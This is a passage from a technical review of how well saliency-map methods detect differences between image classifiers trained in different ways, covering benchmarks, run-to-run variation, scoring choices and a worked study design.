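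A score of 1 means that the new network's map differs from the reference maps about as much as they differ from one another. The distance estimates how different two pictures look to a person. The researchers counted a network as detected by a method if the network's average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of every reference network. For three of the methods, the table shows how many networks each detected.

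| Known difference | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training images repainted to remove texture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Planted trigger | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Class number printed on training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
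| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods did well on the first four differences, most of which also lowered ordinary accuracy noticeably. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM missed one adversarially trained network, which had a perturbation budget of only 0.01. Detection was inconsistent for triggers and printed numbers, and no method detected that a whole class was missing. Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easier than comparing real networks, which differ in more than their random seeds, so they take the failures more seriously than the successes.

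These results confirm that adversarial training changes maps by far more than chance. They don't show what kind of change it is, because the anomaly score measures only the size of a difference, not its direction. A network could get the same score if it had shifted its reliance from the lawn to the dog, if it had shifted it from the dog to the lawn, or if its gradient had merely become smoother.

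The researchers also tested whether the anomaly score was higher for the photographs on which a network behaved unusually. They compared 40 ordinary photographs with 40 containing a trigger. In a random pair with one of each, the trigger photograph had the higher score at least 94% of the time, for each of the six networks and each of the four attribution methods tested. For missing classes, most results were close to the 50% expected by chance. Results for the printed numbers were mixed. With integrated gradients, the figure was between 77% and 85% for networks trained with numbers on a tenth to a half of their images, but 42% for the network trained with numbers on every image. That network had never trained on a photograph without a number, so its maps of ordinary photographs may have been unusual too.

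### Planted triggers and an edge detector

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 that give a particular wrong label when a picture contains a certain patch. They tested whether saliency maps highlight that patch. For 100 pictures with a patch, they computed maps with 16 attribution methods and correlated each map, pixel by pixel, with a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. They did the same for the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

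Only one method, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including the plain gradient, were modestly better than the edge detector on average. The test should have been easy, because the patch is visible, determines the prediction, and appears in every test picture.

Occlusion covers parts of the picture, so its success supports measuring the network's reliance on them directly. Casper and colleagues warn that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones, and features that matter only in combination. The scoring also penalizes a map that highlights only half of the patch, even if the network uses only that half. In a later revision of their paper, Denain and Steinhardt interpret these results as showing that most methods roughly locate the trigger, but no better than a simple baseline.

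Their own trigger results look much better, probably because they compared the maps with those of normal networks. A patch's edges tend to look bright in any saliency map. If the normal networks' maps also highlight these edges, the comparison removes much of their contribution, and what remains is more likely to come from the trigger's effect on the prediction.

### A watermark in every map

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, February 2026) presents a benchmark that shows how large the effect of a conspicuous feature can be. The researchers trained 25 networks to tell cats from dogs on each of three versions of the same data. In the first version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had it, and in the third, none did.

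Performance tests showed that only the networks trained on the first version had learned to use the watermark as a sign of a dog. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100, these networks scored 92.3 when the watermark was associated with dogs and 79.0 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the second version scored 88.7 and 88.6.

The maps barely reflected whether a network had learned to associate the watermark with a class. Clark and colleagues divided the average credit in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. The learned association accounted for at most 3% of the variation in this ratio, while the presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for more than 45%. This held for all five methods they tested: integrated gradients, deconvolution, two versions of LRP and a gradient-based version of SHAP. Many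 of the maps resembled the output of an edge filter.

In a well-known 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to show that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings and found that the maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without any watermarked images. The earlier classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but the highlighted pixels alone were weaker evidence of this than they seemed.

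The researchers took absolute values, so their measure can't distinguish a watermark that counts for "dog" from one that counts against it. They also did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, the two methods that did best at ignoring Yang and Kim's harmless patches. Some of the credit the maps gave the watermark may be accurate, because the watermark did affect networks trained without it, which did slightly worse when half the test pictures had one. But these maps can't show a user which network will fail when the watermark moves to cats.

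### Doctors and nurses

Grad-CAM does have a convincing practical success. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test.

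The maps helped suggest an explanation, but other evidence was needed to support it. A bright face on a map is consistent with a network that relies on a gender stereotype, but also with one that looks for a surgical mask. The pattern of errors, the number of training pictures and the improvement after retraining make the stereotype more likely. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020), a later study of the same task, tried to measure bias numerically from Grad-CAM maps. When the maps were imperfect, these measures greatly overestimated the bias of the unbiased network.

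Selvaraju and colleagues also found that people could pick the better of two networks from maps alone. They showed 54 people maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, for pictures that both had labelled correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. But the networks also differ in design. AlexNet's first filters cover much larger patches of the picture, which by itself tends to make guided backpropagation maps less sharp. People may therefore have preferred VGG-16's maps for a sharpness that comes from its design rather than its higher accuracy.

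### Which differences the maps detect

Saliency maps most reliably tell networks apart when the difference is large, such as between an object network and a scene network. They can also help with a small difference if it is confined to one visible place and someone has named that place in advance. Both conditions matter, since most methods missed a blurred background even when the researchers knew about it, and users overlooked tags that no one had mentioned. Even then, researchers need to compare the maps with those of a normal network, because tags and watermarks also brighten the maps of networks that do not use them.

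Newer methods include such comparisons. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attribution scores, and compares the rankings from three networks over a whole data set. It then tests statistically whether chance could explain the result. This can guard against reading too much into a few pictures, but the method still depends on attribution scores, which may follow edges.

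A new training method rarely produces a difference that is easy to see in saliency maps. If it makes a network rely somewhat less on backgrounds, the change is spread over lawns, skies and rooms that occupy a different part of every photograph. The maps may also look very different for other reasons, as they do after adversarial training, and these larger differences may hide whether the network relies more or less on backgrounds.

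## Which measurements make a comparison of two training methods fair?

The same training method produces a different network each time, because every run starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order. A fair comparison has to separate the method's effect from this random variation and from differences caused by how researchers choose, scale and score the maps.

### How much maps vary between training runs

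Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet18 networks on ImageNette, changing only the random choices. Validation accuracy was between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each photograph, they computed the logit's input gradient in all 30 networks and took the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio compares the two over the whole map:

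$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}$$

The average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 0.59, so the variation between runs was about 70% larger than the pattern they shared. If the runs vary independently, the expected cosine similarity between two networks' maps is roughly $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2)$, or 0.26. In one photograph of a golf ball, the area highlighted by a single network's map hardly overlapped with the average map, but Woerl and colleagues chose their examples to show variability.

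Giving every network the same starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the order of the images matters too. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps also varied between runs, while Grad-CAM maps from the last layer varied less.

Averaging the maps of $n$ networks shrinks the random part by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which gives a ratio of about 3.2 for 30 networks. The average map shows what the training method tends to produce, which is what a comparison of methods should measure, although no single network has this map.

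Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each pool they varied the starting weights, the order of the images, the dropout (units switched off at random during training), or all three. Two networks could have different saliency maps for an image even when they gave it the same label and had nearly equal accuracy. One of the four attribution methods was occlusion, which directly tests what a network relies on, so some of this variation probably reflects real differences between the networks.

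Retraining only the top of a network hides most of this variation. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) kept pretrained networks fixed and trained small add-ons to predict how authentic people would find an image. For most designs, maps were similar across ten retrainings, but maps from different designs agreed only weakly, even when the designs predicted the ratings about equally well.

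Some attribution methods involve randomness. *SAM* (2020) tested one that starts from a random mask and found that changing the random seed altered the maps less for robust classifiers than for ordinary ones. Repeating the calculation for a single network shows how much of the variation comes from the attribution method.

Scores averaged over many photographs are steadier than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* reports that its correlations between image regions stayed stable across training seeds even though the maps varied. But more photographs can't make up for too few networks. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the score between networks and $s$ the standard deviation between photographs. With $k$ networks and $n$ photographs for each, the standard error of the average score is

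$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{s^2}{kn}}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 3 percentage points and $s$ is 20. One network with 1,000 photographs gives a standard error of 3.1 points. Ten networks with 100 photographs each require the same number of maps but give a standard error of 1.1 points.

### Choices that change the maps

If two methods are equally good, each will have the tidier saliency map on about half of the photographs. A researcher with 1,000 test images could then fill a figure with examples that favour either method. Choosing the images at random or scoring all of them avoids this.

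Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, used software to divide images into named segments, such as "person" or "rock", and averaged the saliency map's score for each segment over many images. They note that such a score means little without a comparison. They trained one network on pictures of actions that nearly always took place in a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall, and another on more varied pictures. For all three actions they examined, the person had more importance in the maps of the network trained on varied pictures.

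In another test, some of the zebra training pictures had watermarks. The watermark's rank in the maps rose clearly once 15% of the zebra pictures had one, while accuracy stayed fairly stable until more than 25% did. Clark and colleagues found that maps can highlight a watermark even when the network has never trained on one, so the useful evidence is the change in the watermark's rank between networks rather than its brightness in any one map.

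Software often stretches each saliency map separately so that its scores run from 0 to 1, which can hide differences between networks. Suppose an object fills 20% of a picture. If one network's map scores the object's pixels 0.6 and the background's 0.5, the object gets 23% of the total score. If another network's map scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the object gets 69%. After stretching, both maps are 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so the object gets 100% in both. Using the same scale for both networks would keep the difference, but logits can have different ranges in different networks. Dividing each map by its total score adjusts for range without subtracting the background, so the object's shares stay at 23% and 69%.

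A region's saliency score depends on whether its pixels' scores keep their sign when they are averaged. Suppose half of a lawn's pixels score $+1$ and the other half $-1$. Averaging the absolute values gives the lawn a score of 1. Hinns and Martens average first and then take the absolute value, which gives 0. The first calculation measures how sensitive the output is to the lawn's individual pixels, and the second measures how strongly they count for or against the class on balance. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), which compared 23 attribution methods, found that the sign matters more than researchers had assumed.

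Grad-CAM maps are comparable only between networks with the same grid, because the size of the grid's cells affects how much of a map falls inside an object. In many current networks, the grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a standard 224-pixel photograph. Suppose a map is equally bright on every cell that a 64-by-64-pixel object touches, and dark everywhere else. If the object lines up with the grid, it touches four cells and contains all of the map's brightness. If it moves 16 pixels down and to the right, it touches nine cells and contains only 44%. Software usually blurs the cell borders, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

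**Accuracy.** *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* also found a trade-off between a network's accuracy and the quality of its maps, so a training method that lowers accuracy might improve the maps as a side effect. Using only photographs that both networks classify correctly, as Bhusal and colleagues did, helps somewhat, but one network may still be much more confident than the other. To control for accuracy, Zhang and Zhu added a standard network with deliberately lower accuracy.

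### Overlap scores and their chance levels

If people have outlined the object in each photograph, researchers can measure how much of a map falls inside the outline. One common score is the object's share of the map's total:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{object}} |M_i|}{\sum_i |M_i|}$$

A map with the same score at every pixel has a share equal to the fraction of the picture that the object fills. This chance level can be high because photographers tend to make the subject large.

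In an example with invented numbers, the object fills 40% of the average photograph, so a uniform map has 40% of its saliency inside the object. A new training method raises this share from 47% to 52%, but a simple edge detector scores 55% on the same photographs because objects have more edges than skies and lawns. The new maps may only have become more like edge pictures. Sarpong and Commey also note that even a perfect match with the object's outline doesn't make a map faithful.

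*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* tested whether larger networks have better-placed saliency maps. The study used 11 networks, five attribution methods and three data sets: photographs of pets, chest X-rays from a COVID data set, and chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung. To compute one of its scores, the study selected as many top-ranked pixels as the outlined region contains and counted how many fell inside that region.

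The largest network in a family was significantly best in only 11 of 90 tests of the effect of size. In 31 others, the networks differed significantly but a smaller one matched or beat the largest, and in the remaining 48 they did not differ significantly. Most effects were negligible or small. The researchers also shuffled each photograph's pixels to test how the maps responded, and six of the 30 effect sizes in that test were medium or large.

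The same study compared networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on another data set. Pretrained networks did significantly better in 15 of 60 tests, networks trained from scratch matched or beat them in 15, and 30 tests showed no significant difference. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 with and without pretraining on ImageNet. The chance level is the average share of the picture inside the outline.

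| Images and attribution method | Chance | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, gradient | 29.7% | 33.1% | 36.7% |
| Pets, Grad-CAM | 29.7% | 37.3% | 45.8% |
| COVID X-rays, gradient | 18.1% | 28.8% | 24.7% |
| COVID X-rays, Grad-CAM | 18.1% | 22.9% | 26.6% |
| Collapsed lung, gradient | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Collapsed lung, Grad-CAM | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

On the COVID X-rays, pretraining improved the placement of the maps according to Grad-CAM but worsened it according to the gradient. A paper that reported only one attribution method could have reached either conclusion, depending on which one it used. The scores in the last two rows also need to be compared with chance. A score of 2% is slightly above chance for such small outlines, while the gradient's much higher 33.1% on pets is only 3.4 points above chance.

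The study had three training runs per network. Scores mostly varied little between runs, but one network's Grad-CAM maps of COVID X-rays scored 22.1% with a standard deviation of 5 points. That is nearly as large as the gap to the next larger network in the family, which scored 28.5%.

### A benchmark across network designs

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformer-based networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. One of their scores, the pointing game, measures how often the saliency map's brightest pixel lies in a rectangle drawn around the object. These rectangles are so large that a random pixel falls inside about 60% of the time. On the ResNet-50, eight of 11 methods scored at least 92%, which leaves little room for differences.

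They then measured the share of the map's score that fell inside the exact outline, where chance is 18%. Grad-CAM on one transformer scored 100% in the pointing game but 51% on this measure. None of the six methods they scored this way exceeded 60% on any network. The plain gradient scored 44% on the ResNet-50 and 30% on a standard vision transformer.

The ranking of attribution methods also depended on the network. The average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM did well on most networks but scored 55%, which is below chance, in the pointing game on a network that uses a simplified form of attention. That network still had a 7 by 7 grid, but its last layer spread information more evenly over the image.

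The eight networks differ in size as well as design, and Nishankar and colleagues computed the main results with one random seed, so the benchmark can't show which part of a design causes a difference. But it shows that an attribution method that works well on one network may work badly on another. When two training methods are compared on networks with different designs, a difference in overlap may come from how well the attribution method suits each design.

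### Insertion, deletion and ROAD

Deletion curves test faithfulness without outlines. Researchers remove pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest and plot the probability of the predicted class. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. Insertion curves start from a blank or blurred image and restore the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

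The deletion and insertion tests can rank attribution methods differently. *EvalAttAI* (2023) applied both tests to a standard ResNet, a robust ResNet and a third network that estimates its own uncertainty. Some of the methods that ranked best on deletion ranked worst on insertion.

Deletion areas aren't directly comparable between networks, because some networks lose confidence faster no matter which pixels are removed. *EvalAttAI* therefore divides each result by the result for removing pixels in random order. Suppose network A has an area of 0.20 when pixels are removed in its map's order and 0.40 when they are removed in random order, while network B has areas of 0.12 and 0.20. B has the smaller area for its map, but its ratio is 0.60 and A's is 0.50, so A's map improves more on random order.

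The comparison needs an untrained network as a control, as well as a random order. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps from a ResNet34 with all its weights random did slightly better on deletion than maps of pure noise, so the network's design alone contributes to the score.

The larger problem is that masked images are unlike training images, and the results also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the ranking depended on whether the missing pixels were replaced with noise, a single colour or shuffled pieces of the picture.

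Even for a linear classifier, the ranking of pixels by importance can depend on the value that replaces them. Take $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(0.7, 1)$. Replacing a pixel with black (0) lowers the output by 2.1 for the first pixel and 2.0 for the second, so the first matters more. Replacing it with mid-grey (0.5) lowers the output by 0.6 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so the second matters more. Each ranking is correct for the replacement used.

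ROAD, which Bhusal and colleagues used, makes the gaps less noticeable. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, solving for all the missing pixels together, and adds a little noise. Without the noise, the filled areas would be unusually smooth, and a network could detect the shape of the mask. ROAD takes much less computation than ROAR, which retrains networks on the altered images. But a large filled area still has no detail, so the images remain somewhat unnatural.

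*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* proposes a deletion score designed to keep the altered images within the network's training distribution and to allow comparisons between networks. These measures all have different weaknesses, so a difference between training methods is more convincing if it appears with several replacements and in both insertion and deletion.

### Stronger features with messier maps

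Better features can come with untidier maps. DINO and its successor DINOv2 are vision transformers that learned from images without labels. DINO became known for attention maps that follow the outlines of objects. DINOv2's features work better on most tasks, but Darcet, Oquab and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that its attention maps contain isolated bright spots, often in plain areas of background.

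The spots come from about 2% of the image patches, whose internal values are roughly ten times as large as the others'. These patches hold less information than normal patches about their own part of the image, and more about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network uses patches with little content of their own to store general information. When they added a few spare input slots, called registers, the network used those instead and the spots disappeared.

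Someone who chose between DINO and DINOv2 by the tidiness of their attention maps would pick DINO, which has weaker features. The comparison is imperfect because attention maps aren't input gradients, and the two networks differ in size and training data as well as method. In a photo of a dog, a bright patch of sky in DINOv2's map may carry information about the dog, so the brightness doesn't show that the sky itself was important.

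### Can people use the maps to predict the network?

In the study by Bhusal and colleagues, 65 students rated maps by how informative they seemed. A more demanding test is whether maps help people predict what a network will do.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran such a test with 1,150 people in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants studied examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers for new images. The maps helped people notice that a classifier relied on a misleading background, but didn't help them predict a network's mistakes on ImageNet photographs. An attribution method's score on the usual faithfulness measures was also a poor guide to how much the method helped participants.

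*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found similar results with nearly 1,000 people. Explanations made participants trust even wrong predictions, and didn't let them reliably tell which predictions were right.

These studies compared attribution methods, but the same design would work for training methods. Each network needs its own control group that sees no maps, because one network may be easier to predict than the other. Researchers can then compare how much the maps improve people's predictions for each network.

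### A worked study design

Suppose researchers want to show that a new training method makes a bird classifier rely less on the background than standard training does. They could use CUB-200, which includes outlines of the birds in its photographs.

1. **State the claim as a prediction.** When the background changes and the bird stays the same, the new networks' probability for the correct species should fall by less. The researchers decide before training how large a difference would matter, for example 3 percentage points.
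2. **Train matched networks.** They train ten networks with each method, using the same design, images, augmentations and tuning effort, and the same ten sets of starting weights. If the new networks are less accurate, they add a group of standard networks that they stop training early, so that its accuracy matches.
3. **Compute the maps with controls.** They choose 1,000 test photographs at random and map the log probability of the correct species, with identical settings for every network. They report the bird's share of each map next to the share of the picture that the bird fills, the share for an edge detector, and the share for untrained networks of the same design.
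4. **Measure reliance directly.** They cut out each bird and paste it onto two backgrounds, one from another photograph of the same species and one from a different species, after removing the original birds from both. As with the background gap on ImageNet-9, the difference between the two results, here in the correct species' probability, measures the background's influence.
5. **Check the maps against the measurements.** In each photograph, they replace one region at a time, such as the head, the wings, the branch or the sky, and record the change in the output. The rank correlation between these changes and the map's scores for the regions shows how faithful each network's maps are.
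6. **Compare networks, not photographs.** Each network contributes one average for each measurement. If the background's influence varies between networks with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of 1.3 points. With one network per method, it would be 4.2.

If the new maps are tidier, steps 4 and 5 help to identify the cause.

| Background's influence | Agreement between maps and measurements | Most likely cause of the tidier maps |
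|---|---|---|
| Falls | About the same | The networks rely on different pixels |
| About the same | Improves | The maps report the same reliance more accurately |
| About the same | About the same | Training changed the shape of the gradient |

If the background's influence falls and the agreement improves, there are probably at least two causes. The early-stopped group shows whether lower accuracy alone could have caused either change.

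The direct test of reliance takes far less computation than training the networks. For 20 networks, 1,000 photographs and two backgrounds, it requires 40,000 predictions.
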